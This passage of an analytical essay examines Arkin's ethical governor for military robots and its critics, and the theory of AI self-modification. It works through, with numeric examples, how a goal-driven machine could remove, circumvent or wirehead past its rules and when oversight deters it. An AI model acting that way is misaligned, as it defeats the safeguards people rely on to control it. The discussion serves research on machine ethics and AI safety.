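The total also depends on someone discovering the harm. In the example, troops on the ground found the two dead noncombatants, and the robot detected only the harm to the building. If no troops had been nearby, the first attack would have added 18.75 instead of 57.75, which might not have been enough to switch off the bombs.

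The team described the prototype as a proof of concept, and the scenario shows that the software can take weapons away from the robot after a bad forecast. To test whether the adaptor would also reduce civilian deaths, the team could have run many simulated missions with and without it, using forecasts that were wrong in different ways.

### Why the total only rises during a mission

The robot's guilt level never falls while it is in the field, even as time passes or attacks go as planned. Arkin and colleagues wanted a system that could become less destructive, but never more, when outcomes were uncertain or its estimates proved inaccurate.

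Keeping guilt from fading seems right for a machine that cannot investigate its own mistakes. If guilt faded, the helicopter might be allowed to use its bombs again after a quiet hour, with the same faulty damage estimates. A few attacks without unexpected harm wouldn't prove that anyone had fixed the fault, since the robot might not have fired near an occupied building again.

In one of the psychological models of guilt the team considered, a person who feels guilty toward someone first withdraws, then becomes more willing to engage once there is a chance to repair the harm. The adaptor implements only the withdrawal, so people have to repair the harm after the mission.

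Once guilt passes the maximum, the adaptor bans lethal force, and lowering the guilt value afterwards would not lift the ban. The ban lasts until people complete an after-action review, unless an operator overrides the adaptor in the field and takes responsibility for doing so.

The disadvantage is that mistakes also stay in the total. If a ground unit wrongly reports civilian deaths, the robot loses weapons just as it would if the report were true, and it cannot remove the error. This kind of error is safer for civilians, but it might be more dangerous for soldiers who were counting on the robot to cover them.

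### Changing the rules between missions

Switching off weapons does not change the coded rules. On the next mission, with guilt back at zero, the helicopter would have its bombs again and could make the same mistake. Arkin's design addresses this with after-action reflection, in which the system looks for what caused its guilt and could add prohibitions for future missions. The team had not implemented this part by 2012.

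Only the adaptor would change the architecture's ethical rules. In their 2009 paper on responsibility, Arkin and colleagues call it the "lone adaptive component" among the ethical components and describe how people would supervise it. Changes to the rules would take effect only between missions. Before the next mission, the system would explain any changes to the operator, who could then decide whether using the robot was still responsible. The operator would have to accept in writing any change to the long-term rules, which come from the laws of war.

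These conditions were partly a response to the philosopher Andreas Matthias, who had argued that people cannot fairly be held responsible for a learning machine whose behavior they can no longer predict. Arkin's team replied that the adaptor's changes would be explicit rules, which people can read and correct. For now, they ruled out "subsymbolic" learning in the ethical components, meaning methods such as neural networks that store what they learn as numbers rather than as readable rules.

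Adding a prohibition can only make the governor stricter, because it can never permit an attack that another rule blocks. But this does not guarantee less harm. If a new rule excludes the release position with the lowest damage estimate, the weapon search would move on to the next-best position, which might be worse for civilians and still fall within the limit for that target.

The 2012 paper mentions only added prohibitions, but the 2009 paper refers more generally to changes to the rules. Neither paper describes a mechanism to stop reflection from proposing to weaken or delete a rule. Apart from the controls on long-term memory, the safeguard is that a person reads the change before the robot goes out again. Whether such supervised changes count as self-modification in the objection's sense depends on who has the final say over them.

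The helicopter's bad forecast also shows how hard it would be to draw the right lesson. Reflection might produce a rule against using bombs near civilian buildings even if the real fault was that the estimator used too small a blast radius. In that case, correcting the radius would be a better repair, and it would also improve forecasts in places with no buildings. Some lessons would also need new software. For example, a rule about weddings would be useless until somebody wrote code to recognize them.

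Arkin and colleagues also suggested that the adaptor's parameters might one day be set by reinforcement learning, in which software adjusts its settings by trial and error to raise a score. They had not developed such a mechanism, and they suggested simulation as another way to find good values. Learning the parameters would be riskier than adding prohibitions, because learning could lower a weight as well as raise it.

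If the score rewarded destroyed targets, learning would tend to lower the weights, since a robot that keeps its bombs destroys more. If it counted only civilian harm, the best settings would disarm the robot almost at once. A sensible score would have to balance the two, so somebody would still have to decide how many destroyed targets are worth a civilian life. The operator's review would also become harder, because a weight that has changed from 50 to 31 needs much more explanation than a new rule about hospitals.

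### The criticism that guilt comes too late

LaGrandeur (2015) objects in *Could Artificial Morals and Emotions Make Robots Safer?* that software of this kind starts to work only after the weapon has committed an atrocity. He notes that Arkin admits this but expects the machine to learn to avoid similar situations. LaGrandeur doubts that it would learn enough, because few battlefield situations are identical, and he asks how many atrocities a robot would have to commit before it had enough examples to avoid them all.

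LaGrandeur also finds it too crude to represent guilt as either true or false. This criticism applies to Arkin's 2007 technical report, the only work by Arkin that LaGrandeur cites in his book chapter from the same year, *Emotion, Artificial Intelligence, and Ethics*. It does not apply to the later prototype, in which guilt is a number that grows by different amounts and the robot loses weapons in stages as that number rises.

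The point about timing does apply to the prototype. The adaptor could not have saved the two people the first bomb killed. The governor was supposed to prevent that attack, and the adaptor is meant for cases where the governor has already failed.

LaGrandeur's doubt about learning is a stronger objection to after-action reflection than to the loss of weapons. A new prohibition helps only if it covers the next dangerous situation. If it is too narrow, it may never apply again, and if it is too broad, the robot may hardly be able to fight. Switching off the bombs avoids this problem because the robot can't drop them, whether or not it recognizes that a new situation resembles an old one.

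In 2012, Arkin and colleagues defended the adaptor by arguing that a robot that can "throw down one's arms" after unanticipated events is better than one with no such mechanism. That is probably true, provided commanders don't trust the governor more because they expect the adaptor to catch its mistakes.

It is also a low standard, because the robot could be compared with one that stops firing after the first unexpected death and waits for a person to find out what happened, rather than with one that has no adaptor. Arkin's design already allows this, since the designer or commander sets the maximum. If the maximum had been 50 instead of 100, the helicopter would have lost all its weapons after the first bomb, and the Hellfire attack would not have taken place. The same setting would also end other missions over a single bad estimate or a false report.

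## Who can change or lift the rules

The governor and the adaptor both depend on settings that people control, such as the mission's rules and the guilt threshold. The responsibility advisor has to make clear who is responsible for those choices.

Arkin and colleagues considered that an operator might order the robot to do something unlawful, or that the robot might break the law because of a gap or mistake in its coded rules. In the second case, some responsibility falls on people far from the battlefield, such as the officer who writes the rules of engagement and the programmer who translates them into code. The team pointed out that badly worded or communicated rules of engagement have often contributed to war crimes and unnecessary deaths among soldiers.

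### Five steps before a mission

The team built the part of the advisor that runs before a mission. It takes the operator through five steps:

1. The operator enters a name, a military ID number and the date of their latest training. The software checks these with a server that stands in for the military's information network.
2. The operator chooses a mission from a library of missions that a commander has already approved.
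3. The advisor displays the mission's obligations one at a time in plain language. The operator clicks to confirm each one and then sees related cases from the news, with the laws of war that apply to them.
4. The advisor displays any prohibitions that have changed since the operator's training, and the operator confirms these in the same way.
5. The operator types their name to accept responsibility for the mission.

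The advisor then passes the obligations and prohibitions to the governor. The operator reviews every obligation but only the new prohibitions, since training should already have covered the permanent ones.

Under the written design, the operator must understand the justification for each obligation and consider what expert ethicists concluded about similar past missions. The prototype only offers news cases and records a click. An operator preparing the tenth mission of the week might accept the obligations without reading them, as most people have done with a software license.

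To test the system's feasibility, an experimenter played a naive user who logs on and tries to start a mission. One scenario was the Taliban funeral that the team also used for the governor. The advisor correctly showed the user that the mission required attacks on enemy targets but that the law prohibited attacks near cultural property. The other scenario came from a video known as "Apache Rules the Night", in which a helicopter fires on three insurgents planting a bomb, killing two and wounding the third. The pilot is then told to kill the wounded man. For a drone on a similar mission, the advisor displayed the user's duties toward prisoners of war.

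This test showed that the system displays the right text for the mission. It did not measure whether operators read the text, understand it or decide differently because of it, since the only user was an experimenter acting as the operator. The team wrote that further experiments would compare users with and without the advice to see which group followed the laws of war more closely. That comparison could also show that the advice does harm, because an operator who has just confirmed a list of obligations to attack might feel more entitled to fire.

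The helicopter scenario also shows a limit of advice given before a mission. The order to kill the wounded man came during the attack, and the pilot could have known the law well and still obeyed the order. A warning at the moment of firing would be more useful in that case, and the team planned one as part of its override design.

### How an override works

Arkin and colleagues took their reasons for allowing overrides from Michael Walzer, who accepts that leaders may break the laws of war only when they face an imminent catastrophe, and must then bear the guilt. The team wanted the robot itself to obey those laws without exception and left any decision to break them to people. Once people override the governor, the team considers the robot an extension of the soldier rather than autonomous, and the soldier accepts all responsibility for what it does.

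The team's override reverses the value of permission-to-fire, the variable that enables the weapons. The table below gives the four possible cases, with a last column for a simpler rule that would let the operator only stop attacks:

| Governor's setting | Operator's signal | Final permission in Arkin's design | Final permission if the operator can only stop attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not fire | None | Cannot fire | Cannot fire |
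| Do not fire | Override | Can fire | Cannot fire |
| May fire | None | Can fire | Can fire |
| May fire | Override | Cannot fire | Cannot fire |

Arkin's version is an exclusive OR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. If G is the governor's setting and O the operator's signal, the final permission is

P = G XOR O

The same signal therefore stops an attack that the governor permits and releases one that it forbids. The simpler rule is

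P = G AND NOT O

and it differs from Arkin's only in the second row, where the weapons stay off.

Using one signal for both purposes creates a hazard. Suppose the governor has permitted an attack on a convoy, and the operator sees an ambulance join it and sends an override, which turns the weapons off. A second later the robot detects the ambulance, and the governor withdraws its permission. If the override signal is still on, it reverses this decision too and turns the weapons back on, even though the operator and the governor now agree that the robot should not fire.

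The team's text sets different requirements for using the signal to stop an attack and using it to permit a forbidden one, which suggests that a finished system would have handled the two uses separately. One operator can stop an attack immediately from the console, without first reading an explanation. Permitting a forbidden attack requires two coded messages, sent in the proper order by two authorized people, ideally the operator and an immediate superior. Neither message may originate on the robot's own platform, so the robot cannot permit the attack itself.

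The two-key requirement would remove the hazard only if the software kept checking for the second key. If it checked once, when the signal arrived, a stop command sent with one key could still turn into a release. Separate signals would be safer. With R for a two-key release and S for a stop, the rule would be

P = (G OR R) AND NOT S

and a stop would always win.

Before releasing an attack, the operator has to read an explanation of each prohibition the attack would violate and check it off. The system then records the override and automatically notifies legal counsel in the US military and at international authorities. The team expected operators to think harder if they knew this notice would be sent. While the override lasts, the software keeps checking the rules and displaying violations, and the operator has to pull the trigger twice, with a warning in between.

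Even with these safeguards, Arkin and colleagues did not generally recommend giving people the power to authorize a forbidden attack, and wrote that "it may be wise to omit it entirely". People could then intervene only to prevent attacks. Omitting the power seems right, because the military would lose very little. In the kind of catastrophe Walzer describes, commanders could still break the rules with weapons that people operate directly. If the robot includes this override, anyone who obtains two codes can turn the governor off for an attack, and the lawyers hear about it only after the decision.

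### Sparrow's objection that nobody is responsible

The advisor was partly a response to the philosopher Robert Sparrow, who argues in *Killer Robots* (2007) that using autonomous weapons is unethical because nobody can fairly be held responsible for the crimes they commit. He imagines an aircraft controlled by an artificial intelligence that deliberately bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The AI has not mistaken the target and has reasons for the attack, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human who did this would face a charge of war crimes.

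Sparrow considers three candidates for the blame and rejects all of them. The programmers built a machine to make its own choices, so the more autonomous it is, the less its choices are theirs. The commanding officer ordered its use but did not choose this attack. The machine cannot be responsible because nobody can punish it. Sparrow allows that an army could insist on blaming the officer, but officers would then sometimes take the entire blame for actions "over which they had no control". Danaher (2017), in *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*, treats this passage as the classic statement of the problem.

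The argument also depends on the premise that a just war requires someone to be responsible for each death. Sparrow defends this requirement as a minimal form of respect for the enemy, whose lives should matter enough for somebody to answer for taking them. He adds that families are owed an explanation, and that war crimes trials would be pointless if nobody could be identified as the culprit. He accepts that accidents sometimes leave no one to blame, but objects to weapons for which this is the typical result.

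Arkin and colleagues reply that the problem is solvable if people explicitly accept responsibility at every step. They add that most people do not consider the partly autonomous weapons already in military use unethical, such as cruise missiles and the Phalanx gun that defends ships. They make an exception for anti-personnel mines, which they think people condemn because mines cannot tell soldiers from civilians. Sparrow thinks mines are wrong partly because nobody takes responsibility for deciding whom they kill.

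A signature establishes who will answer for an attack, but Sparrow asks whether it would be fair to blame that person. We would not blame an officer for a storm just because the officer had signed a form accepting responsibility for the weather. The responsibility advisor therefore meets Sparrow's objection only if the person who signs can predict and control what the robot will do.

The rules in Arkin's prototype are readable, and his team argues that because people can inspect the robot's beliefs, responsibility returns to those who designed, deployed and commanded it. The team explicitly left learning robots out of this part of its argument. The prototype has no reasons of its own for killing prisoners. If it bombed a surrendering column, as the aircraft in Sparrow's example does, the cause would be something like a missing rule, a perception error or an override, and investigators could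 ask who had been careless. Sparrow's aircraft, by contrast, forms and revises its own beliefs and learns from experience. He says that weapons which merely find their own way to a target raise no new ethical questions. Arkin's robot falls between these weapons and the aircraft, since it selects targets but does so under rules that people wrote.

Other writers rely on military practice. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, divides responsibility across the chain of command. Schieman, in *The Soldier's Share*, treats the weapon as a sophisticated tool and argues that commanders can be to blame for crimes they neither ordered nor expected. His example is Steven Green, an American soldier in Iraq who took part in the rape and murder of a fourteen-year-old girl and killed her family. Green had earlier told a psychiatrist, a chaplain and his battalion commander that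 he wanted to kill, and his superiors left him on duty. Schieman holds them partly to blame because they had overwhelming evidence that he was unfit to serve.

The same reasoning would apply to a commander who sends out a robot despite reports that it confuses farmers with guerrillas. It covers most realistic cases, because there is usually some evidence of a weapon's faults before a disaster. It is less convincing when careful people could not have foreseen the failure, and Schieman expects commanders to need more foresight and competence with new weapons than they did with older ones.

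People may also blame the machine, whether or not philosophers think they should. Hellström's *On the Moral Responsibility of Military Robots* describes an experiment in which 21% of participants held a computer morally responsible for wrong decisions, such as giving patients too much radiation. In another, people blamed a delivery robot more when it decided for itself whether to continue than when it asked a human to confirm. An operator might blame an armed robot in the same way. The advisor has the modest benefit of making that excuse harder to use, because the operator typed their name before the mission.

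### Matthias on who controls the governor

Sparrow's argument concerns blame after a crime. Andreas Matthias doubts that the people in charge of the governor would want it to work at all. In *Algorithmic moral control of war robots* (2011), he argued that the comparison with a steam engine is dangerously misleading, because the designer and operator of a war robot have a conflict of interest that those of a steam engine do not. He concluded that this conflict makes effective control impossible in the form Arkin proposed.

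The owner of a steam engine wants its governor to work, because an engine that runs too fast may wreck the factory. But an army wants to win, and an ethical governor that blocks a useful attack makes that harder. The army also writes the governor's rules, rates the targets and holds the override codes.

In *Wir müssten schon über ein alternatives Universum reden*, Reisener and Lehr (2012) interviewed Matthias about his paper *Is the Concept of an Ethical Governor Philosophically Sound?* He told them that impartial moral rules would sometimes favor the enemy, which no army would accept, so the military would build in an interpretation that favored its own side. Officers write the rules of engagement in secret, and nobody outside can hold them to account. The code would also be secret, even though enemy soldiers have an interest in whether it treats them lawfully. Matthias said that for the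 idea to be taken seriously, independent third parties would have to build the moral software, and the public would have to be able to read it. He doubted this would ever happen and preferred an international ban.

Matthias also argued that rules of engagement contradict each other. Arkin's book quotes rules for the Kosovo conflict that protect civilian objects but also allow attacks on enemy aircraft in enemy airspace, which Matthias reads as including airliners. This objection to the governor is weaker, because a single prohibition outweighs every obligation, so the governor would block the attack if the protection of civilian aircraft were coded as a prohibition.

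His main argument identifies a real weakness, but "impossible" is too strong. Armies do restrict themselves, for reasons that include discipline, the law and public opinion. The American ban on attacking cemeteries was one such restriction. A governor could enforce a restriction that senior commanders want but a frustrated operator might ignore. It offers much less protection when the commanders themselves want the restriction lifted.

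Arkin does not seem to have answered Matthias directly, but parts of the 2009 design reduce the problem. The two keys keep one operator from acting alone, and the notice to international authorities would give outsiders some information. These safeguards still depend on the army that runs the software. An army that wanted to hide an unlawful attack could disable the notice, or remove the need for an override by deleting the prohibition before takeoff.

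Matthias also worried about losing the human ability to refuse orders. In the interview he cited Germans who saved lives by disobeying under the Nazis, and soldiers who would not shoot at protesters during the Arab Spring. Arkin's team agrees that a robot should refuse unlawful orders, and the governor is built to do so. But its refusals come from a database, which its owners can edit in a way that a government cannot edit its soldiers' consciences.

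### The experiment with one changed line

An attacker needs no authority over the rules if the software is easy to alter. Vanderelst and Winfield (2018), in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, show that the alteration can be small. They placed two humanoid Nao robots in an arena with two buttons on the floor, one that brought a reward and one that brought a penalty. A red robot played a human who did not know which button was which, while a blue robot knew and could help.

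About once a second, the blue robot's "ethical layer" considered five actions: doing nothing, walking to the left or right button, and pointing to the left or right button. It predicted where both robots would end up after each action, guessing the human's goal from the direction of movement and assuming that the human would follow any advice. It then scored each predicted outcome for the human and for itself with the formula

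q = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(d − 0.25)))

where d is the distance in meters from the wrong button. Someone standing on the wrong button scores about 0.08, and someone a meter away from it scores almost 1. The layer carried out the action with the highest total value if the gap between the best and worst actions was more than 0.2.

One line of code determined whose score counted. Vanderelst and Winfield tried three versions of it:

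| Version | Value the robot maximizes | If the human heads for the right button | If the human heads for the wrong button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical | The human's score | Does nothing | Points to the right button, and the human turns around |
| Competitive | Its own score | Goes there itself and blocks the human | Goes to the right button and lets the human lose |
| Aggressive | Minus the human's score | Points to the wrong button, and the human turns around | Does nothing |

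Each situation was run three times, and a robot programmed to believe all advice stood in for the human, so this small demonstration does not show how often real people would be fooled. Winfield (2018), in *Why ethical robots might not be such a good idea after all*, calls the ease of the change hardly surprising. A robot has to predict what will hurt people in order to protect them, and it can use the same predictions to hurt them.

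A similar reversal is possible in Arkin's design. If a fault or an attacker left the override signal permanently on, and the two-key check failed, the exclusive OR would reverse every decision the governor made, so the drone would bomb the funeral instead of the convoy. The stop-only rule would fail much more safely, since a signal stuck on would only disarm the robot.

Vanderelst and Winfield discuss three ways a robot's ethics could go wrong. A manufacturer might hide unethical behavior in its product, as Volkswagen did with its diesel engines. A user or technician might choose bad settings, which hard-coding the rules would prevent. Vanderelst and Winfield consider hackers the most serious danger, because hard-coding the rules does not keep them out. They argue that explicit ethics make a robot uniquely vulnerable by concentrating control of its behavior in a few rules. They conclude that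 this risk raises serious doubts about putting ethical decision-making into safety-critical machines such as driverless cars.

Vanderelst and Winfield's argument is weaker for armed robots. They reason that a hacker would find it far harder to turn a car into a weapon if the car had no explicit ethics, but an armed drone is already a weapon. A drone that had no governor and a controller as crude as the one in Arkin's simulation would attack the funeral without being hacked. A governor does give attackers a new target and coded information about what the robot should protect, but an enemy who wanted to bomb a hospital could find it on an ordinary map.

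In an earlier version of the paper, Vanderelst and Winfield (2016) suggested that a robot could check with a secure server that its ethical rules had not been tampered with, and shut down if the check failed. In the 2018 version, a failed check disables only the ethical rules, and the robot keeps running without them. This may be sensible for a household robot that is safe enough without the rules, but in an armed drone it would let an attacker remove the governor by jamming the radio link to the server. A failed check in a drone should switch off the weapons instead. Jamming would then disarm the drone, however, and Arkin wanted autonomy partly so that robots could keep working without a link.

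Winfield's approach still relies on fixed rules. In a July 2025 talk, Winfield (2025) described pairing the consequence engine with a hard-wired ethical rule.

### Putting the check in the operating system

In *Ethical Regulation of Robots Must Be Embedded in Their Operating Systems* (2015), logicians and AI researchers Naveen Govindarajulu and Selmer Bringsjord propose making ethical checks much harder to remove. They imagine that NATO has equipped its military robots with excellent ethical controls that run as ordinary programs on top of the operating system. Terrorists steal a robot, delete those programs and keep everything else. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord compare this to disabling a car's speed limiter, which many owners can do without making the car any harder to drive.

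The proposed remedy is an "ethical substrate", a layer of the operating system between the robot's sensors and motors and all its higher-level software. Every planned action would have to pass through it. Ideally, the substrate would also have to approve any change to the software, including adding, updating or deleting modules.

An example with a care robot shows the value of checking the whole system. One module requires the robot to meet a patient's needs. Another records that the patient needs money and that the robot has no legal way to earn any. The robot also has the information that it could get money by selling drugs, and its designers have forbidden illegal acts. Each module passes when the software checks it alone. When a theorem prover checks everything together, it finds that the robot must give the patient money and therefore must sell drugs, which contradicts the ban on illegal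 acts. The substrate could then reject the new module or look for the smallest change that restores consistency.

Arkin's governor is already in roughly the right place, but because it is a bolt-on component, a thief could probably remove it as easily as an engineer can add it. Moving it into the operating system would help if the motors and weapons could not work without it. *Ethical Regulators and Super-Ethical Systems* proposes something similar, with ethics modules that work like device drivers. A robot without a valid module for gun law could not use its gun. A central authority would issue the modules, which would also partly provide the independence Matthias wanted.

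Thieves with a workshop could still remove the substrate by installing a different operating system, or bypass it by wiring the weapon to a new computer. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord say that the thieves' trick would not work on a robot with a substrate, but they define their imagined future that way and did not test the claim. *Logicist Machine Ethics Can Save Us* also specifies, without testing, a substrate that nobody can remove or modify. The proposal is still worth carrying out because it would make theft less useful and take away the easiest method. It would not restrain a government that builds its own robots, since that government would also write the substrate.

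In 2015 the proposal was mostly a plan. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord had no access to the operating systems of medical or military robots, and they acknowledged that their laboratory's system did not meet their requirement because it used ethical reasoning only when it classified a situation as ethically charged. They also wanted a formal proof that the substrate works as specified, but noted that very few people have the training to produce one.

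Arkin's design leaves the approval of software changes to people, and this is the part of the substrate proposal that his governor most clearly lacks. A substrate that had to approve every new module would apply the same test whether the module came from a contractor, a hacker or the robot itself.

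## How the self-modification objection works

According to the self-modification objection, a capable enough robot, like a person, could have a reason to disable its rules, because they sometimes keep it from its goal. It would not have to resent its designers or dislike being controlled.

The AI researcher J. Storrs Hall describes an early form of this worry in *The Age of Virtuous Machines*, a chapter of his 2007 book *Beyond AI*. AIs that improve themselves might remove any conscience their programmers gave them, or leave it out of the successors they program. Hall attributes the worry to other people and is more hopeful himself.

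Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, apply the argument to machines that follow ethical rules. They imagine a "machine superoptimizer", which is extremely good at achieving its goals in many environments, and suppose that its designers add rules about what it may do "outside of" those goals. The machine would recognize the rules as obstacles and do everything in its power to get past them. It could delete the part of its source code that contains them, or create new machines without them.

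Neither text sets the argument out step by step, but it needs five premises:

1. The machine pursues a goal that the rules sometimes obstruct.
2. The machine does not itself value keeping the rules.
3. The machine represents the rules as something it could change.
4. The machine can act on the rules, or build a successor without them.
5. The machine is able enough to succeed.

If all five are true, removing the rules is a means to the machine's goal, and a machine that picks the most effective means will remove them whenever the benefits outweigh the drawbacks.

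Muehlhauser and Helm limit the argument to future AI systems whose goals take the form of a utility function, a formula that assigns a value to each state of the world. They exclude the reinforcement learning agents of 2012, partly because such an agent doesn't model itself and therefore can't protect or improve its own hardware, so it doesn't satisfy the third premise.

Hall, who is more hopeful, in effect rejects the second premise. He proposes giving AIs initial traits that they would want to keep however much they improved themselves, such as knowledge of game theory and the ability to guarantee their trustworthiness. A machine that benefits from being trusted would be worse off if it deleted whatever makes it trustworthy. But this depends on the machine needing others' cooperation, and Hall concedes that very large differences in ability between AIs could remove the pressure to cooperate.

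### Removal and circumvention

Removal means deleting or disabling a rule, and circumvention means obeying it literally while defeating its purpose. Suppose a machine's goal is to keep wounded enemy soldiers from returning to the fight, and a rule forbids it from bombing a hospital. The machine could remove the rule and bomb the hospital, or it could obey the rule and bomb the power station that supplies the hospital.

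| Premise | Does removal need it? | Does circumvention need it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The rules obstruct the goal | Yes | Yes |
| 2. The machine does not value the rules | Yes | Yes, but what matters is whether it values their purpose |
| 3. It represents the rules as changeable | Yes | No |
| 4. It can act on the rules or build a successor | Yes | No |
| 5. It is able enough | Yes, to change the rules before people stop it | Yes, to find an action that the rules permit |

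Circumvention requires less than self-modification because it can happen in an ordinary search for a good plan. A planner might consider thousands of options, discard those the rules forbid and choose the highest-scoring one left. If bombing the power station is still on the list and scores best, the planner will choose it, even if nothing in its software represents the hospital rule as an obstacle. Preventing the machine from changing its rules does not help, since it can circumvent them without changing them.

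Muehlhauser and Helm compare a machine getting around its rules to a lawyer exploiting loopholes in a legal code, and expect far worse results from a superoptimizer. The rule writers have to anticipate every harmful option, because the machine needs to find only one they missed. Muehlhauser and Helm do not claim that less capable machines would be equally good at finding loopholes, and the number of loopholes a machine can use depends on how many kinds of action it can take.

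Building a successor is harder to classify. It resembles circumvention because the original machine keeps its rules and may never break one. But the machine that ends up acting has no rules, and this case depends on the fourth premise, so it is better classified as removal. Protecting the rule database from editing is not enough to prevent it.

### Omohundro on barriers

Muehlhauser and Helm cite the computer scientist Steve Omohundro for the claim that a machine would try to remove its rules. Omohundro (2007) argues in *The Basic AI Drives* that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain tendencies, which he calls drives, unless their designers explicitly counteract them. Omohundro (2009) uses the example of a chess-playing robot to explain the argument in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a talk on the paper at a 2008 workshop where Arkin also spoke.

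Omohundro defines an intelligent system as one that takes the actions most likely to accomplish its goal. Some of those actions change the system's own software or hardware. A chess robot that adopts a faster algorithm will play better in every later game, so a single change can help it a great deal. Omohundro argues that if such a change serves its goal, an intelligent machine will try to get around any barrier its designers put up, such as denying it access to its own code. It might also persuade or trick a human operator into making the change.

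He then considers designers who build the restriction into the machine as a "revulsion" to editing its own code. The machine could get around this rule by building other agents to run the improved computations, or by adding an interpreted layer, a program that runs on top of its original code, and making all its changes there. Either way, it would get most of the benefit of self-modification without editing its original code.

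Omohundro is writing here about self-improvement, and Muehlhauser and Helm extend his argument to ethical rules. The extension is reasonable, since limited ability and ethical rules can both keep a machine from its goal. But greater ability helps with almost any goal, while an ethical rule hinders the machine only when it blocks a useful action. A machine therefore has much less reason to remove a rule that blocks one mission in a thousand than to improve its abilities.

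The argument also depends heavily on Omohundro's definition. He says it does not matter whether engineers build the system from neural networks, theorem provers or anything else, and supports this with the expected utility theorem from economics. Under this theorem, others can exploit an agent unless it behaves as if it maximizes the expected value of some utility function. In his example, someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis would travel in circles, wasting time and energy.

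The theorem concerns the consistency of choices. It does not show that a particular program predicts what would happen if it edited itself. One could describe a thermostat that holds a room at a steady temperature as maximizing a utility function, but it has no process for evaluating changes to its own wiring. At most, the theorem supports the first premise. The third and fourth depend on what a particular machine represents and what it can do.

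Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, disputes the assumption that capable, goal-seeking systems will naturally try to improve themselves and argues that their incentives are more complicated. Omohundro himself expects machines to be very careful about changing themselves, because a mistake that altered their goals would do damage for the rest of their existence. Doubts about self-improvement only partly weaken the objection, because a machine can delete a rule without becoming more intelligent.

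### A worked example

Suppose a machine carries out missions worth 10 points each and values nothing but points. Its rules block 30% of the missions, and disabling them costs 1 point per mission in effort. Its average score per mission is then

- with the rules: 0.7 × 10 = 7
- without the rules: 10 − 1 = 9

The machine disables the rules. In general, if b is the share of missions that the rules block, V the payoff of a mission and c the cost of disabling the rules, it does so whenever

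b × V > c

Since 0.3 × 10 is 3, which is more than 1, the machine would remove the rules. With the other numbers unchanged, it would leave them alone if they blocked fewer than 10% of its missions. The machine therefore has the most reason to remove the rules that interfere most with its goal, and those may well be the rules people most need.

A higher penalty for disabling the rules protects less than it seems to if the machine incurs it only once. Suppose disabling the rules deducts 20 points but turns them off for good. The machine would lose points overall on a single mission, but over seven missions it would gain 21 points, more than enough to offset the penalty. Permanent changes are so valuable to Omohundro's chess robot for the same reason.

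The machine might also fail. Let p be its chance of success, with the cost back at 1 point per mission. If a failed attempt merely leaves the rules in place, trying is worthwhile when p is greater than one third. If people notice every failed attempt and shut the machine down, so that it scores nothing, it needs

10p − 1 > 7

or a chance of success above 80%. Supervision can therefore deter a machine even when the other four premises are true, but the deterrent weakens as the machine becomes more capable.

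Now change what the machine values. Suppose it scores a mission that requires a forbidden act at −20 instead of 10. If it disabled the rules and then carried out every mission, its average would be

(0.7 × 10) + (0.3 × −20) − 1 = 0

This is far below the 7 it gets by keeping the rules. If it disabled them and still declined the forbidden missions, it would get only 6, because disabling the rules loses it a point and gains it nothing. The second premise is now false, and the machine has no reason to disable the rules.

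A score above −20 for forbidden missions can also protect the rules. A machine that can decline these missions gains from disabling the rules only if it scores each forbidden mission above 3.33, because 0.3 × 3.33 is about 1, the number of points it loses by disabling them. A score of 3 would be low enough to protect the rules, but if the loss fell to half a point, the machine would disable them. Only a score of zero or less protects the rules however small the loss becomes.

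Finally, suppose the machine again values only points, but none of its available actions affects the rules. It can drop a bomb, fire a missile, change course or hold fire. Disabling the rules would still be worth 9 and keeping them 7, but disabling them is not one of the options the machine compares, so it keeps the rules even though it doesn't value them.

That protection depends on the list of actions. It fails if an engineer later gives the machine a tool that can edit files, and it does not prevent the machine from circumventing the governor with actions it already has.

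### When a rational agent changes its own goals

Omohundro also argues that machines will protect their goals. A machine whose goal is to win chess games would win fewer of them if that goal changed, so it has a reason to keep its utility function. This seems to conflict with the objection, because machines that protect what their designers put into them would have no obvious reason to delete their rules.

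Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, worked out mathematically when an agent would change its own goals. At every step in their model, the agent takes an action in the world and chooses the utility function or the policy it will have at the next step. A policy is a complete rule for choosing actions. The agent can make any change to itself at any time, which deliberately overstates what real machines can do.

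The main example is a generally intelligent agent that plays chess through a text interface and receives rewards between 0 and 1 based on whether it makes legal moves and wins. A bug in the interface lets the agent type a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1, the highest possible value. Whether the agent uses the bug depends on how it evaluates the future.

Everitt and colleagues assume that an agent values later rewards less, multiplying each one by a factor γ for every step of delay. A constant reward r is then worth r / (1 − γ) in total. Suppose γ is 0.9, so that the total is ten times the reward. Suppose also that the agent averages 0.6 per step if it keeps trying to win, and 0.1 if it stops caring and moves at random. With these illustrative numbers, the three types of agent in the paper would compare their options as follows:

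| Agent | How it evaluates the future | Keeps its goal | Uses the bug | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | By whatever goal it will have then | 6 | 10 | Uses the bug |
| Ignorant | By its current goal, expecting to play as before | 6 | 6 | Is indifferent |
| Realistic | By its current goal, expecting its play to change | 6 | 1 | Keeps its goal |

The hedonistic agent gives itself a perfect score and may then act only to stay switched on. The ignorant agent has no reason either to change itself or to avoid doing so, and might damage itself by accident. This matters for the third premise because a machine that does not represent its rules as changeable will not plan to remove them, but might still break them while doing something else.

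The theorem about the realistic agent bears most directly on Omohundro's claim. If such an agent starts out making the best choices according to its original utility function, every later version will also make the best choices according to that function. To see why, suppose the agent switched to a policy that would choose worse in some situation it might reach. The expected total, measured by the original function, would then be lower than if it had not switched, so switching could not have been the best choice. The agent may still change itself in harmless ways, such as making its code faster.

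The theorem rests on strong assumptions. The agent has to foresee what each change would do to its later behavior and judge the results by its current goal. Neither its utility function nor its beliefs about how the world will respond may depend on the changes themselves. The agent also has to choose perfectly from the start. The guarantee covers only situations that the agent's own choices can lead to, so a later version might behave badly in situations that should never arise. Everitt and colleagues set aside most details of how engineers would build such an agent, and they leave learning about the effects of self-modification for later work. A real machine that forecasts poorly could lose its goals by mistake.

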